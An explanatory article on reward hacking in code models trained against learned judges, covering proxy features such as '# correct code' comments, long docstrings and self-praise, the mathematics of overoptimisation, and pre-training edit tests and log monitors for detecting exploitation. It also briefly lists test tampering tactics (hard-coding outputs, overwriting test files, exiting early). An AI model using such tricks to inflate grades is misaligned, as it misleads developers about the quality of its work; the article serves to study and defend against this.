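# How code models trained on a learned judge exploit its proxy features, and how to detect it

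## Learned judges and how code models are trained on them

Code models are language models that write programs. After a code model has learned from existing text and code, its developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring programs more likely. The score often comes from running tests, but it can also come from a learned judge, a second model that grades the program by reading it or by looking at the page it draws. Some of a judge's errors are systematic, meaning that certain surface features raise the grade whether or not the program is good. Training can then fill the code model's output with those features, which raises the score without improving the programs.

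*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a comment changing a judge's verdict. A house has one socket, and a power strip turns one socket into A sockets. The program must print the smallest number of strips that leaves at least B sockets free. The program being judged prints 0 whenever B is smaller than A, so with A = 4 and B = 3 it prints 0 when the answer is 1. The judge's written reasoning included a description of this fault, and its verdict was "incorrect". When the researchers added the comment "# correct code" at the top of the program, the reasoning still included the correct output of 1, but the verdict changed to "correct".

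The judge graded the two versions separately rather than side by side, but the effect on training is the same, because the program with the comment gets the better grade even though both behave identically. All six judges in the study were susceptible to cues of this general kind, and Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that cues in a judge's prompt also shift verdicts on unchanged code. The comment is a proxy feature, a property that raises the judge's score but does not itself make the artefact better. An artefact is whatever the code model has to produce, such as a function, a patch, a program or a web page. If this judge had supplied the reward in a training run, the code model could have gained as much from writing the comment as from fixing the bug.

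### Why developers use judges

A learned judge of correctness is useful mainly for code that can't run on its own or lacks thorough tests, which describes much code. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that test feedback works only on self-contained executable code, and that code without outside dependencies is very rare in practice. This requirement also excludes most code in languages that compile whole modules at once, such as Rust, Go and Swift. A language model can write the missing tests, but the methods for this often check generated programs and generated tests against each other, and the resulting tests can be brittle or wrong.

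How bad the shortage is depends on the task. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and sorted the tasks by the kind of check available. Checking a function written from a description takes little effort, since one can run it, but checking a fix for an issue in a large repository takes much more. A code completion is often a fragment that does not run, and execution signals for security repairs are often weak or missing.

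There are also qualities that no test can settle. Paul and colleagues train their judges on five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. A test harness can time a program, but it can't check whether a colleague could maintain the code or whether a web page looks good.

Developers also use judges outside training. In agent systems, where a model plans, calls tools and retries, a judge may rank candidate patches before anyone compiles or reviews them, and may determine when the system stops or calls in a human, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Some of these systems use a judge ensemble, a group of judges whose scores the developers combine or compare.

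### The training loop

Each round of training begins with a task, such as writing a function that merges two sorted lists. The policy, the code model being trained, samples several artefacts for the task, and the judge scores each one. An update rule then adjusts the policy's weights to make artefacts like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the next round starts from the adjusted policy.

Training can involve a very large number of rounds. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, including one called R1-Zero. That model trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 samples per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored outputs. Fixed rules scored the outputs in that run, but a judge would do its scoring at the same point in the loop.

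Two kinds of learned judge can fill that place. A reward model is a network that has learned from comparisons or labels to output a numerical score. The usual training data are pairs of artefacts with a mark on the better one, and the usual link between scores and marks is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Here s is the network's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training minimises −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) over the pairs, which pushes the winners' scores above the losers'. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself and doesn't show that the code works. Anything that regularly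 separates winners from losers in the data, including length or a confident tone, can raise the score.

Guo and colleagues took precautions against this when they built a reward model for general helpfulness. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of responses four times in random order, and they kept only the pairs with a clear gap in score. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses across the 66,000 pairs. All the judgments still came from DeepSeek-V3, so its consistent errors could pass into the reward model.

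An LLM judge needs no such training. It is a general language model prompted with the task, the artefact and often a rubric (a written list of criteria). Some LLM judges grade a single artefact, as Moon and colleagues' did by giving a short explanation and then "correct" or "incorrect". Others choose the better of two, as in Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. A developer can revise an LLM judge in minutes by editing the prompt, but small edits that nobody thought important can also change the verdicts.

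Developers have several ways of putting the scores to use:

- **Best-of-n** samples n artefacts and keeps the one with the highest judge score. The policy's weights stay as they were, unless the developers go on to fine-tune the policy on the winners.
- **Preference training** uses the judge to mark one artefact of a pair as chosen and the other as rejected, then raises the policy's probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form.
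- **GRPO**, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each sample with the others for the same task. A sample's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four programs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their GRPO advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so the update makes the last program more likely and the first less likely. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so when all the scores lie close together, a tiny gap counts as much as a wide one would in a more spread-out group.

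GRPO also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. It clips the effect of any single update, and it penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally the starting model. In the DeepSeek-R1 runs, the developers replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

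### When a higher score is a false gain

True quality is how well an artefact does what was wanted, regardless of the judge's score. Proxy exploitation is a rise in the judge's score that comes from proxy features rather than true quality. Establishing that it has happened requires a second measurement, independent of the judge, over the same period of training, because the judge's score rises with or without exploitation.

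Held-out tests, which are executable tests that neither the policy nor its training reward ever uses, can provide an independent measure of quality. Researchers often report the results as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Human reviewers can also provide an independent measure, as can a held-out judge that only checks results and never rewards or selects them, though it may share the training judge's errors. If the training judge's score rises while a relevant independent measure stays flat, this suggests proxy exploitation. Overoptimisation is continuing to train after increases in the judge's score stop improving true quality. It typically appears as an independent measure that rises, peaks and then declines while the judge's score keeps rising.

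Guo and colleagues plot a divergence of this sort. When they used their helpfulness reward model for training, the reward trended upwards while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, went down. They call this reward hacking, the broader term for high reward without the intended result. This is only suggestive evidence about code judges. The reward model had learned only from non-reasoning questions, and contest problems call on different skills, so part of the fall may be lost ability rather than exploitation of a proxy feature. A cleaner demonstration would measure reward and performance on the same outputs.

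Proxy exploitation is different from test tampering, though people often confuse the two. A policy rewarded by tests can raise its reward without solving the task by writing a program that hard-codes the expected outputs, overwrites the test file, or exits before the failing check runs. These methods exploit the test set-up, and the system may not have a learned judge. The two problems need separate fixes, such as sealing off exposed test files to address tampering and improving a judge that overrates confident comments to address proxy exploitation.

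Training can also break down, making outputs incoherent and lowering the judge's score. Guo and colleagues report that clipping updates too loosely may cause instability, and that they lowered the sampling temperature (the randomness in the model's choice of words) in a later stage because higher values produced incoherent text. Held-out test scores would also fall in such a run, so someone who looked only at the tests might conclude that the policy had exploited the judge. The judge's score distinguishes the two cases, because proxy exploitation requires it to rise.

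The hardest case to distinguish from exploitation is a real gain in a quality that the tests do not measure. If a judge rewards readable code and the code becomes more readable, the judge's score rises while the pass rate stays flat, just as it can under exploitation. Guo and colleagues report a similar case, with a simple rule in place of a judge. Their models tended to mix Chinese and English while reasoning, so they added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language then stayed consistent, mathematics results held steady, and coding results fell slightly. They kept the reward because it made the output easier for people to read, which the coding benchmark did not measure.

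So the independent measure has to cover the quality the judge was supposed to reward. For readability, that means using human readers or a held-out judge with some evidence that it is accurate. The tests then check that the code still works.

### DeepSeek's two choices, and practice in 2026

DeepSeek has both adopted and rejected learned rewards for code. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used about 40,000 code and mathematics prompts, and every code prompt came with test cases. They decided against a simple reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. Some prompts had few tests with incomplete coverage, which made that signal noisy because a wrong program could pass and earn full reward. Instead, they trained a reward model on the test results and used its score. This clearly outperformed the raw pass/fail signal on two in-house test sets, Leetcode and Leetcode-zh,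 and they used it in all later experiments. The result is good evidence that a learned reward can work better than raw results from limited tests at that amount of training, but it doesn't show what would happen in much longer runs.

Seven months later, a team with many of the same members used rule-based rewards instead of a learned judge to train DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, code and logic. For contest programs, a compiler and a fixed set of test cases determined the reward. Guo and colleagues left out neural reward models because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. To add test cases where there were too few, they had a language model write generators for large and adversarial inputs, and they selected the cases that exposed flaws in incorrect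 submissions.

They still used learned judges for some tasks. When selecting fine-tuning data, they had DeepSeek-V3 grade some answers against a reference solution. They also used reward models to score responses to general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage, because training on those scores for longer could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, adds that preference rewards came late because they were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

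The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues worried that tests would let errors through, while Guo and colleagues worried that a model would find the judge's errors over a long training run. The weight each concern deserves depends on the quality of the tests and on how hard one intends to optimise.

Masud and colleagues, whose survey runs to December 2025, find that execution-based rewards, such as test results, remain dominant, while preference-based rewards are growing fastest. Paul and colleagues likewise observe that post-training for code generation mostly avoids reward models, which they regard as a missed opportunity. Where tests and a judge are both available, Masud and colleagues recommend a gate, a mechanical condition that an artefact must meet before the judge's score counts. Posterior-GRPO, for example, adds a score for the quality of the model's reasoning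 only after the program has passed its tests. Fixed weighted sums of several signals are still common, however, and they allow a high judge score to make up for a failed test.

Masud and colleagues also complain that papers often report final performance with too little evidence about the reward, so readers cannot tell real progress from exploitation of one particular reward. They ask authors to track whether reward and accuracy diverge during training.

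## Why optimisation finds the judge's errors

Training can exploit a judge's errors without anything in the loop looking for them, because each update favours high scores whatever earned them. To see how much of a gain comes from proxy features, one can split the judge's score J into two parts:

J = Q + B

Q is true quality and B is the contribution of proxy features, both measured in points on the judge's scale relative to the policy's average output. A program with a confident comment might have B = 1, and the same program without it might have B = −1. The training code receives only the judge's score, J, so a point of B counts for as much as a point of Q.

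### How much of a gain is real

Best-of-n is the easiest case to work out. Suppose Q and B vary independently across a policy's programs for one task, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so J has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 programs has a J about 3.5 points above average. Q and B contribute equally to the spread in J, so each accounts for half of the 3.5-point gain the developer sees, and quality rises by only about 1.8.

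When the two spreads differ, the real share of the gain is

Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(B)) = 1 / (1 + Var(B)/Var(Q))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for normal quality with independent normal errors, and show that it holds approximately when the errors are confined to a narrow range. With n = 100 and the standard deviation of Q fixed at 1, the formula gives:

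| Standard deviation of B | Gain in J | Gain in Q | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 20% |

During training, a worse judge's score rises more than a better judge's, while quality improves less. Choosing the judge whose score rose more would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

The ratio also depends on the policy. If none of its programs contain comments, a judge's bias toward comments adds nothing to Var(B). If all its programs for a task are about equally good, Var(Q) is small and even a slight bias can determine which one scores highest.

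Some of a judge's error is random and changes when the judge scores the same program again. Best-of-n also selects programs whose scores were raised by random error, but training can't teach the model to reproduce that error, because nothing in the program predicts it. A preference for long docstrings (the descriptions at the top of functions) pushes the model in the same direction at every update, so its effect accumulates.

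The errors can also grow during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a high score usually goes with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Adding a surface feature also tends to be easier than solving the task better, so the feature spreads first. The survey offers this as a hypothesis that organises many earlier findings, and it fits the measurements described below.

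### When quality falls outright

In the normal model, more selection always increases quality, so overoptimisation never sets in. At n = 10,000, J rises by about 5.4 and Q by about 2.7, so half the gain in J is false. Quality can fall only if one of the model's assumptions fails.

Independence is the most obvious assumption to question, because a proxy feature can reduce quality. A policy that uses up its output limit on commentary may cut the program short, and needless layers of structure make code harder to maintain. Suppose Q still has a standard deviation of 1, B has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.75. The variance of J is then 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, as in the first example, and best-of-100 again raises J by about 3.5. But each one-point increase in J now comes with a loss of 0.25 in Q, so the selected program is about 0.9 points worse than average. The judge's scores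 alone can't distinguish this case from the first example, where quality rose by 1.8.

A ceiling on quality has a milder effect because, by itself, it only makes quality level off. A sorting function that handles every input correctly can't become more correct. Once most samples reach that point, the remaining differences in J come from B, so raising the score further doesn't improve quality. The ceiling can still contribute to a fall in quality, because proxy features become the only way left to raise the score, and some of them may do damage.

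A third possibility is that the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows. Huge errors are then uncommon but not vanishingly rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that with such a judge, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet are no better than it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

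For example, suppose one in a million of the starting model's outputs scores above 1,000 through a fluke of the judge. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time adds roughly 10 points or more to its average score. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), less than half that of best-of-2. The other 99% of outputs are the same as before, so quality hardly changes.

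Kwa and colleagues also studied selection that keeps only outputs scoring above a cut-off. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of quality, the average quality of the remaining outputs may rise at first, but it returns to its starting level as the cut-off rises, because an extreme score is almost always the result of an extreme error. This mechanism doesn't push average quality below that level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, raising the cut-off keeps improving average quality.

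Errors can average zero at every level of quality without being independent of quality. In one of their examples, a judge scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right, but its errors on middling outputs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. At a high cut-off, nearly all the outputs that pass are middling ones with large upward errors, because these are far more common than extremely good outputs.

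Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for general text. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only two or three hundredths of a point. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails. An LLM judge that grades from 0 to 10 can't have heavy tails, because its scores are bounded. For such a judge, proxies that reduce quality are the more plausible danger.

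### Small preferences under GRPO

GRPO's rescaling of scores within each group can turn a slight preference into a strong push.

For example, four equally correct programs might score 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.4, where the last has a longer docstring. The mean is 8.1 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so the advantages are about −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the last. The update makes the program with the long docstring more likely and the other three less likely, although all four work. The advantages would be the same if the last program had scored 8.01 or 10, because one sample above three tied ones always gets √3. A program that was the only correct one in its group would also get +1.73.

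The docstring matters much less when the programs differ in correctness. Suppose two wrong programs score 3.0, a correct one scores 8.0, and a correct one with the longer docstring scores 8.4. The advantages are about −1.00, −1.00, +0.92 and +1.08. The 0.4 points for the docstring now add only 0.15 to the advantage, compared with 2.3 before. As the policy improves over a run, there are more tasks that it solves on every attempt, so more of its groups look like the first example and the judge's minor preferences determine a growing share of the updates.

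The opposite problem arises when a judge gives every sample the same score. Each sample's difference from the mean is then zero, so the judge does not help rank the samples. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Correct Is Not Enough*, where they trained a planner, a model that writes out the reasoning for a task. A second, frozen model turned the reasoning into a program. Half the planner's reward came from checking the program. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning changed the frozen model's success rate.

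One version took the quality score from a general 7-billion-parameter model prompted with a rubric. This judge gave the top mark to 573 of 600 logged samples, so it could hardly rank the samples in a group. Average pass@1 on four code benchmarks was 51.5%, compared with 54.9% for a reward model trained to separate sound reasoning from subtly flawed versions of it. Training on execution results alone gave 52.3%, so the prompted judge was no better than having no judge, at least in this set-up. The judge graded plans rather than programs, but the calculation within each group is the same for both.

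A judge that gives almost every program the top mark can still have a large effect on training. If three programs in a group score 10 and one scores 9, the one that scores 9 gets a normalised advantage of −1.73. The few lower scores then steer the training, and they may be arbitrary.

### The first measured curves

Two experiments, neither about code, measure the gap between score and quality especially directly. The earlier is a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, which used general written instructions. People had often seen overoptimisation before then, but measuring it carefully would have taken an enormous number of human comparisons, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of the humans.

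This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with the gold model. In the terms used above, the proxy's score is J and the gold score is Q.

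They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives d ≈ 1.9 for n = 100 and d ≈ 3.2 for n = 60,000. The fitted curves, with the gold score set to zero at the start, are:

- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

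α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gains fade. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about n = 150, and by n = 60,000 a third of the peak gain is lost. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and bends down more slowly.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still fit. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

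Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so quality held up for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 of them, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made surprisingly little difference. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Because this comparison covers only two policy sizes, it is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

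Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

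If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, so something else must contribute to the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the α term partly to ordinary selection on noise and the β term mostly to outputs moving outside the range that the proxy learned from. In their example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible explanation from theory. The reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, so they think the decline came from dependence between error and quality. They concede that OpenAI's models may have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

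If the decline happens because the model moves away from the proxy's training data, retraining the proxy during the run should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run of total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They derived this from the fitted curve and did not test it. The result assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and it can't hold for unlimited k.

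The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a learned judge. The experiment therefore misses any errors that the gold model shares with people's hasty judgments, and reward models tend to resemble one another more than they resemble humans. The paper also cautions that its policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

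*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to DPO and similar methods, which need no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve, although the measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the output. A correction for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so subtracting a judge's best-known bias may not be enough to fix it. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

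*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) models how performance depends on both the amount of preference data and the KL divergence. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It implies that adding preference data quickly becomes less effective as a defence, because once the data are the limit, making use of twice the KL budget requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

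### Injecting a known bias

Gao and colleagues could measure the total gap between score and quality, but they couldn't identify which feature caused it. A real judge has many biases, and nobody knows in advance when a policy will start to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, one LLM judge grades each output against a rubric, and a second checks only for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it is present. Training uses the sum, while the researchers log the two parts separately.

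They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two kinds of task: following detailed instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench). They tested four biases on each task, towards particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, a rigid output format, and self-praise, such as a closing remark that the answer meets every requirement. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, possibly because the model rarely produced those features there.

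Wang and colleagues counted exploitation as having started when the average reward exceeded the rubric score by a set margin while a set share of the top-scoring outputs contained the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common starting step. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful outputs than in unsuccessful ones. The last column below gives the trained model's score on a test of the same skill (IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for health).

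| Task and injected bias | Starting step (range) | Odds ratio | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |

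Wang and colleagues define a bias's discoverability as the time it takes for exploitation to begin. On both tasks, exploitation began earlier for features that accompanied good answers, though there were only six runs. Their explanation is that training on real quality already makes such a feature more common, so the bonus applies to more examples. Docstrings and tidy formatting probably accompany correct code, so a model could start exploiting a code judge's bias towards them early, though the experiment did not test this.

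Exploitability is how fast the feature spreads once exploitation has begun. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, apparently because the format was hard to write. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the words every time, the tone and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, and the format only 66% of the time.

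A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier. For the word bias on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. But on VerInstruct, a larger bonus did not make exploitation spread faster. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. GRPO's rescaling may be part of the reason, since a bonus of any size produces the same advantages within a group of equally good outputs.

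The biased runs all finished below unbiased training, and some finished below the starting model. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4. The runs with word and tone biases ended slightly above the starting model, so exploitation had removed most of the improvement. The self-praise run fell to 36.1. On IFBench, the starting model scored 31.7 and unbiased training raised this to 33.3, while all three biased runs ended below the starting model, with self-praise again the worst. Self-praise also had the lowest odds ratio on both tasks, as expected if proxies associated with poor quality do the most harm.

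Some of this damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by another LLM. The VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the model trained without an added bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same habits.

CHERRL's biases are simpler than real ones, because each adds a fixed bonus for a single feature. The rubric judge also has any biases it already had, so its score only approximates quality. Two authors graded outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and the judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

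Because the steps where exploitation starts are known, the environment can also test methods for detecting it. The researchers built an LLM agent that reads a training log containing only the step, the task, the rubric, the output and the total reward. The agent compares early and late outputs, guesses which feature is spreading, counts that feature at different steps, and then searches more finely around the point where the count rises. The better of two versions was off from the reference steps by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the slow format run. It cost about five cents per run. General coding agents given the same logs were less accurate. A simpler monitor that examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time detected nothing in three of the six runs.

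Comparing only the first and last outputs is a poor substitute for this search. In a development run, an agent that did so recognised the exploitation but dated its start to step 631 instead of step 116. Even the agent that used the search sometimes misdescribed the feature, for instance calling the polite endings "meta-commentary padding", so a person would still have to read the outputs before correcting the judge. All six runs in the evaluation contained exploitation, so it could not measure how often the agent would report exploitation in a run that had none.

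## Testing which features the judge rewards before training

Wang and colleagues could track the exploitation in CHERRL because they had chosen the judge's bias. A developer with an ordinary judge has to find its biases first. This takes the least compute before training, when the programs stay fixed and only the judge has to run. The basic method is a single-feature edit test, in which the developer takes programs already known to be correct or incorrect, changes one feature without changing what the programs do, and compares the judge's scores before and after.

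### Running the test

1. Collect correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks, and run tests to establish which are which. Samples from the policy itself are more relevant than polished human code.
2. Score every program twice without editing it, to see how much the verdicts vary on their own.
3. Make the same edit to every program, then rerun the tests to confirm that its behaviour has not changed.
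4. Score the edited programs with the same prompt and settings.
5. Report the change in acceptance, or in average score, separately for correct and incorrect programs.

Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect programs matters because a bias towards acceptance raises accuracy on correct programs and lowers it on incorrect ones. These changes partly cancel in overall accuracy, which can even rise.

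Small shifts in acceptance rate are hard to tell from chance. Suppose an edit to 200 programs turns 20 rejections into acceptances and 10 acceptances into rejections. Acceptance rises by 5 points, but the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the true shift could plausibly be between zero and 10 points.

If the judge gives numerical scores, the developer can compare the shift with the score gap between correct and incorrect programs for the same task. A shift that is small compared with that gap can still matter under GRPO, as the earlier docstring example showed.

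A judge that gives everything the same score, as Han and colleagues' prompted judge nearly did, passes the edit test. So the developer also needs to try edits that change behaviour, such as replacing `<` with `<=` in a loop condition, and check that the score falls when an edit breaks the program.

*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) builds its benchmark from edits of this second kind. The researchers altered the meaning of programs under strict score ceilings, so they knew roughly what score each altered program deserved. LLM judges ranked the programs decently but scored them too low, so their absolute scores were unreliable without calibration. Scoring every program too low by the same amount does no harm under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the error, but it would matter if a developer accepted only programs above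 a fixed score. On qualities other than function, conventional rule-based metrics did better than the LLM judges. Complex agent-based judges gave individual programs less stable scores from run to run, which is a good reason to score the unedited programs twice.

### Candidate proxies in program text

The following program should print the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It leaves out n itself, so for n = 4 it prints 6 instead of 10.

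```python
n = int(input())
total = 0
for i in range(n):
    total += i
print(total)
```

None of these edits changes its output:

| Feature | Example edit |
|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | Add `# correct code` at the top |
| Claim of expertise | Add `# Written by a senior engineer` at the top |
| Claim of inexperience | Add `# I'm new to coding` at the top |
| Variable names | Rename `total` to `qLmRzTbWkePdXsVhNcYgJoUa` |
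| Unused function | Add `def double(x): return 2 * x` and never call it |
| Length | Repeat `total = total` ten times before the loop |
| Descriptive comment | Add `# add each number to the total` inside the loop |
| Docstring | Add `"""Read n and print a sum."""` at the top |
| Misleading comment | Add `# print the largest digit of n` at the top |

Whether a feature is a proxy depends on what the developer wants the judge to grade. A docstring doesn't affect whether a program gives the right output, so a judge of correctness should ignore it. An accurate docstring can make code more readable, so a test of a readability judge should add an empty or repetitive docstring instead.

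Most of these edits also make the program longer. To separate the effect of a comment's content from the effect of its length, the developer can add a neutral comment of the same length, such as `# program 12`, and compare the two shifts in score. Judges that score rendered web pages also respond to visual features, which a later section covers.

### Six edits and six judges

Moon and colleagues ran an early and thorough version of this test in 2025. They chose 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) and took one correct and one incorrect human submission for each problem, 2,000 programs in all. The incorrect programs compiled but gave wrong answers, so the study does not test whether judges accept invalid syntax. The researchers removed the existing comments, applied each edit, and compiled the edited programs to check them. A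 language model wrote the misleading comments, so three of the researchers also read those programs to make sure it had not damaged the code.

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have long surpassed them, so the figures are not estimates for current judges.

The table gives the average absolute shift, in percentage points, across all judges, languages and both kinds of program. Moon and colleagues report the four middle averages, and the first and last can be calculated from their published results.

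| Edit | Average shift | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" comment | 16 | Higher for every judge in every language |
| Comment describing the wrong task | 15.3 | Lower in all but one comparison |
| Claim of inexperience | 5.6 | Lower in 95% of comparisons |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 4.3 | Higher in 80% of comparisons |
| One unused function | 3.1 | No consistent direction |
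| Claim of expertise | 1.7 | Mixed |

The small effect of claimed expertise is odd, because those comments also contained assurances about the code. One of them credited an expert developer and guaranteed a correct solution. The two-word comment had roughly nine times the effect. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore wrongly conclude that claims in comments don't affect a judge's scores.

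Moon and colleagues looked more closely at two of the edits with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. Random one-letter variable names lowered acceptance slightly, but names of two letters or more raised it, and the effect grew with length up to the 48 letters they tried. Human readers would probably find such names harder to follow. Adding more unused functions also made their effect clearer. With eight of them, the average program was more than five times as long, and acceptance rose from 79.7% to 89.3% for correct programs and from 36.5% to 53.4% for incorrect ones. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

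Misleading comments had the opposite effect. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell by 26.7 points when a comment described a different task, and in one case the researchers examined, the judge used the false description in its reasoning. Training on such a judge would discourage false comments, which is mostly harmless, but the same bias could do damage when the judge chooses between patches to an old codebase with outdated comments.

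Larger models were no more robust in these tests. Comments describing the wrong task shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1, and the larger Llama model's verdicts also shifted more than the smaller one's. This may be partly because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model accepted only 12% of correct Python programs before any edit, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall.

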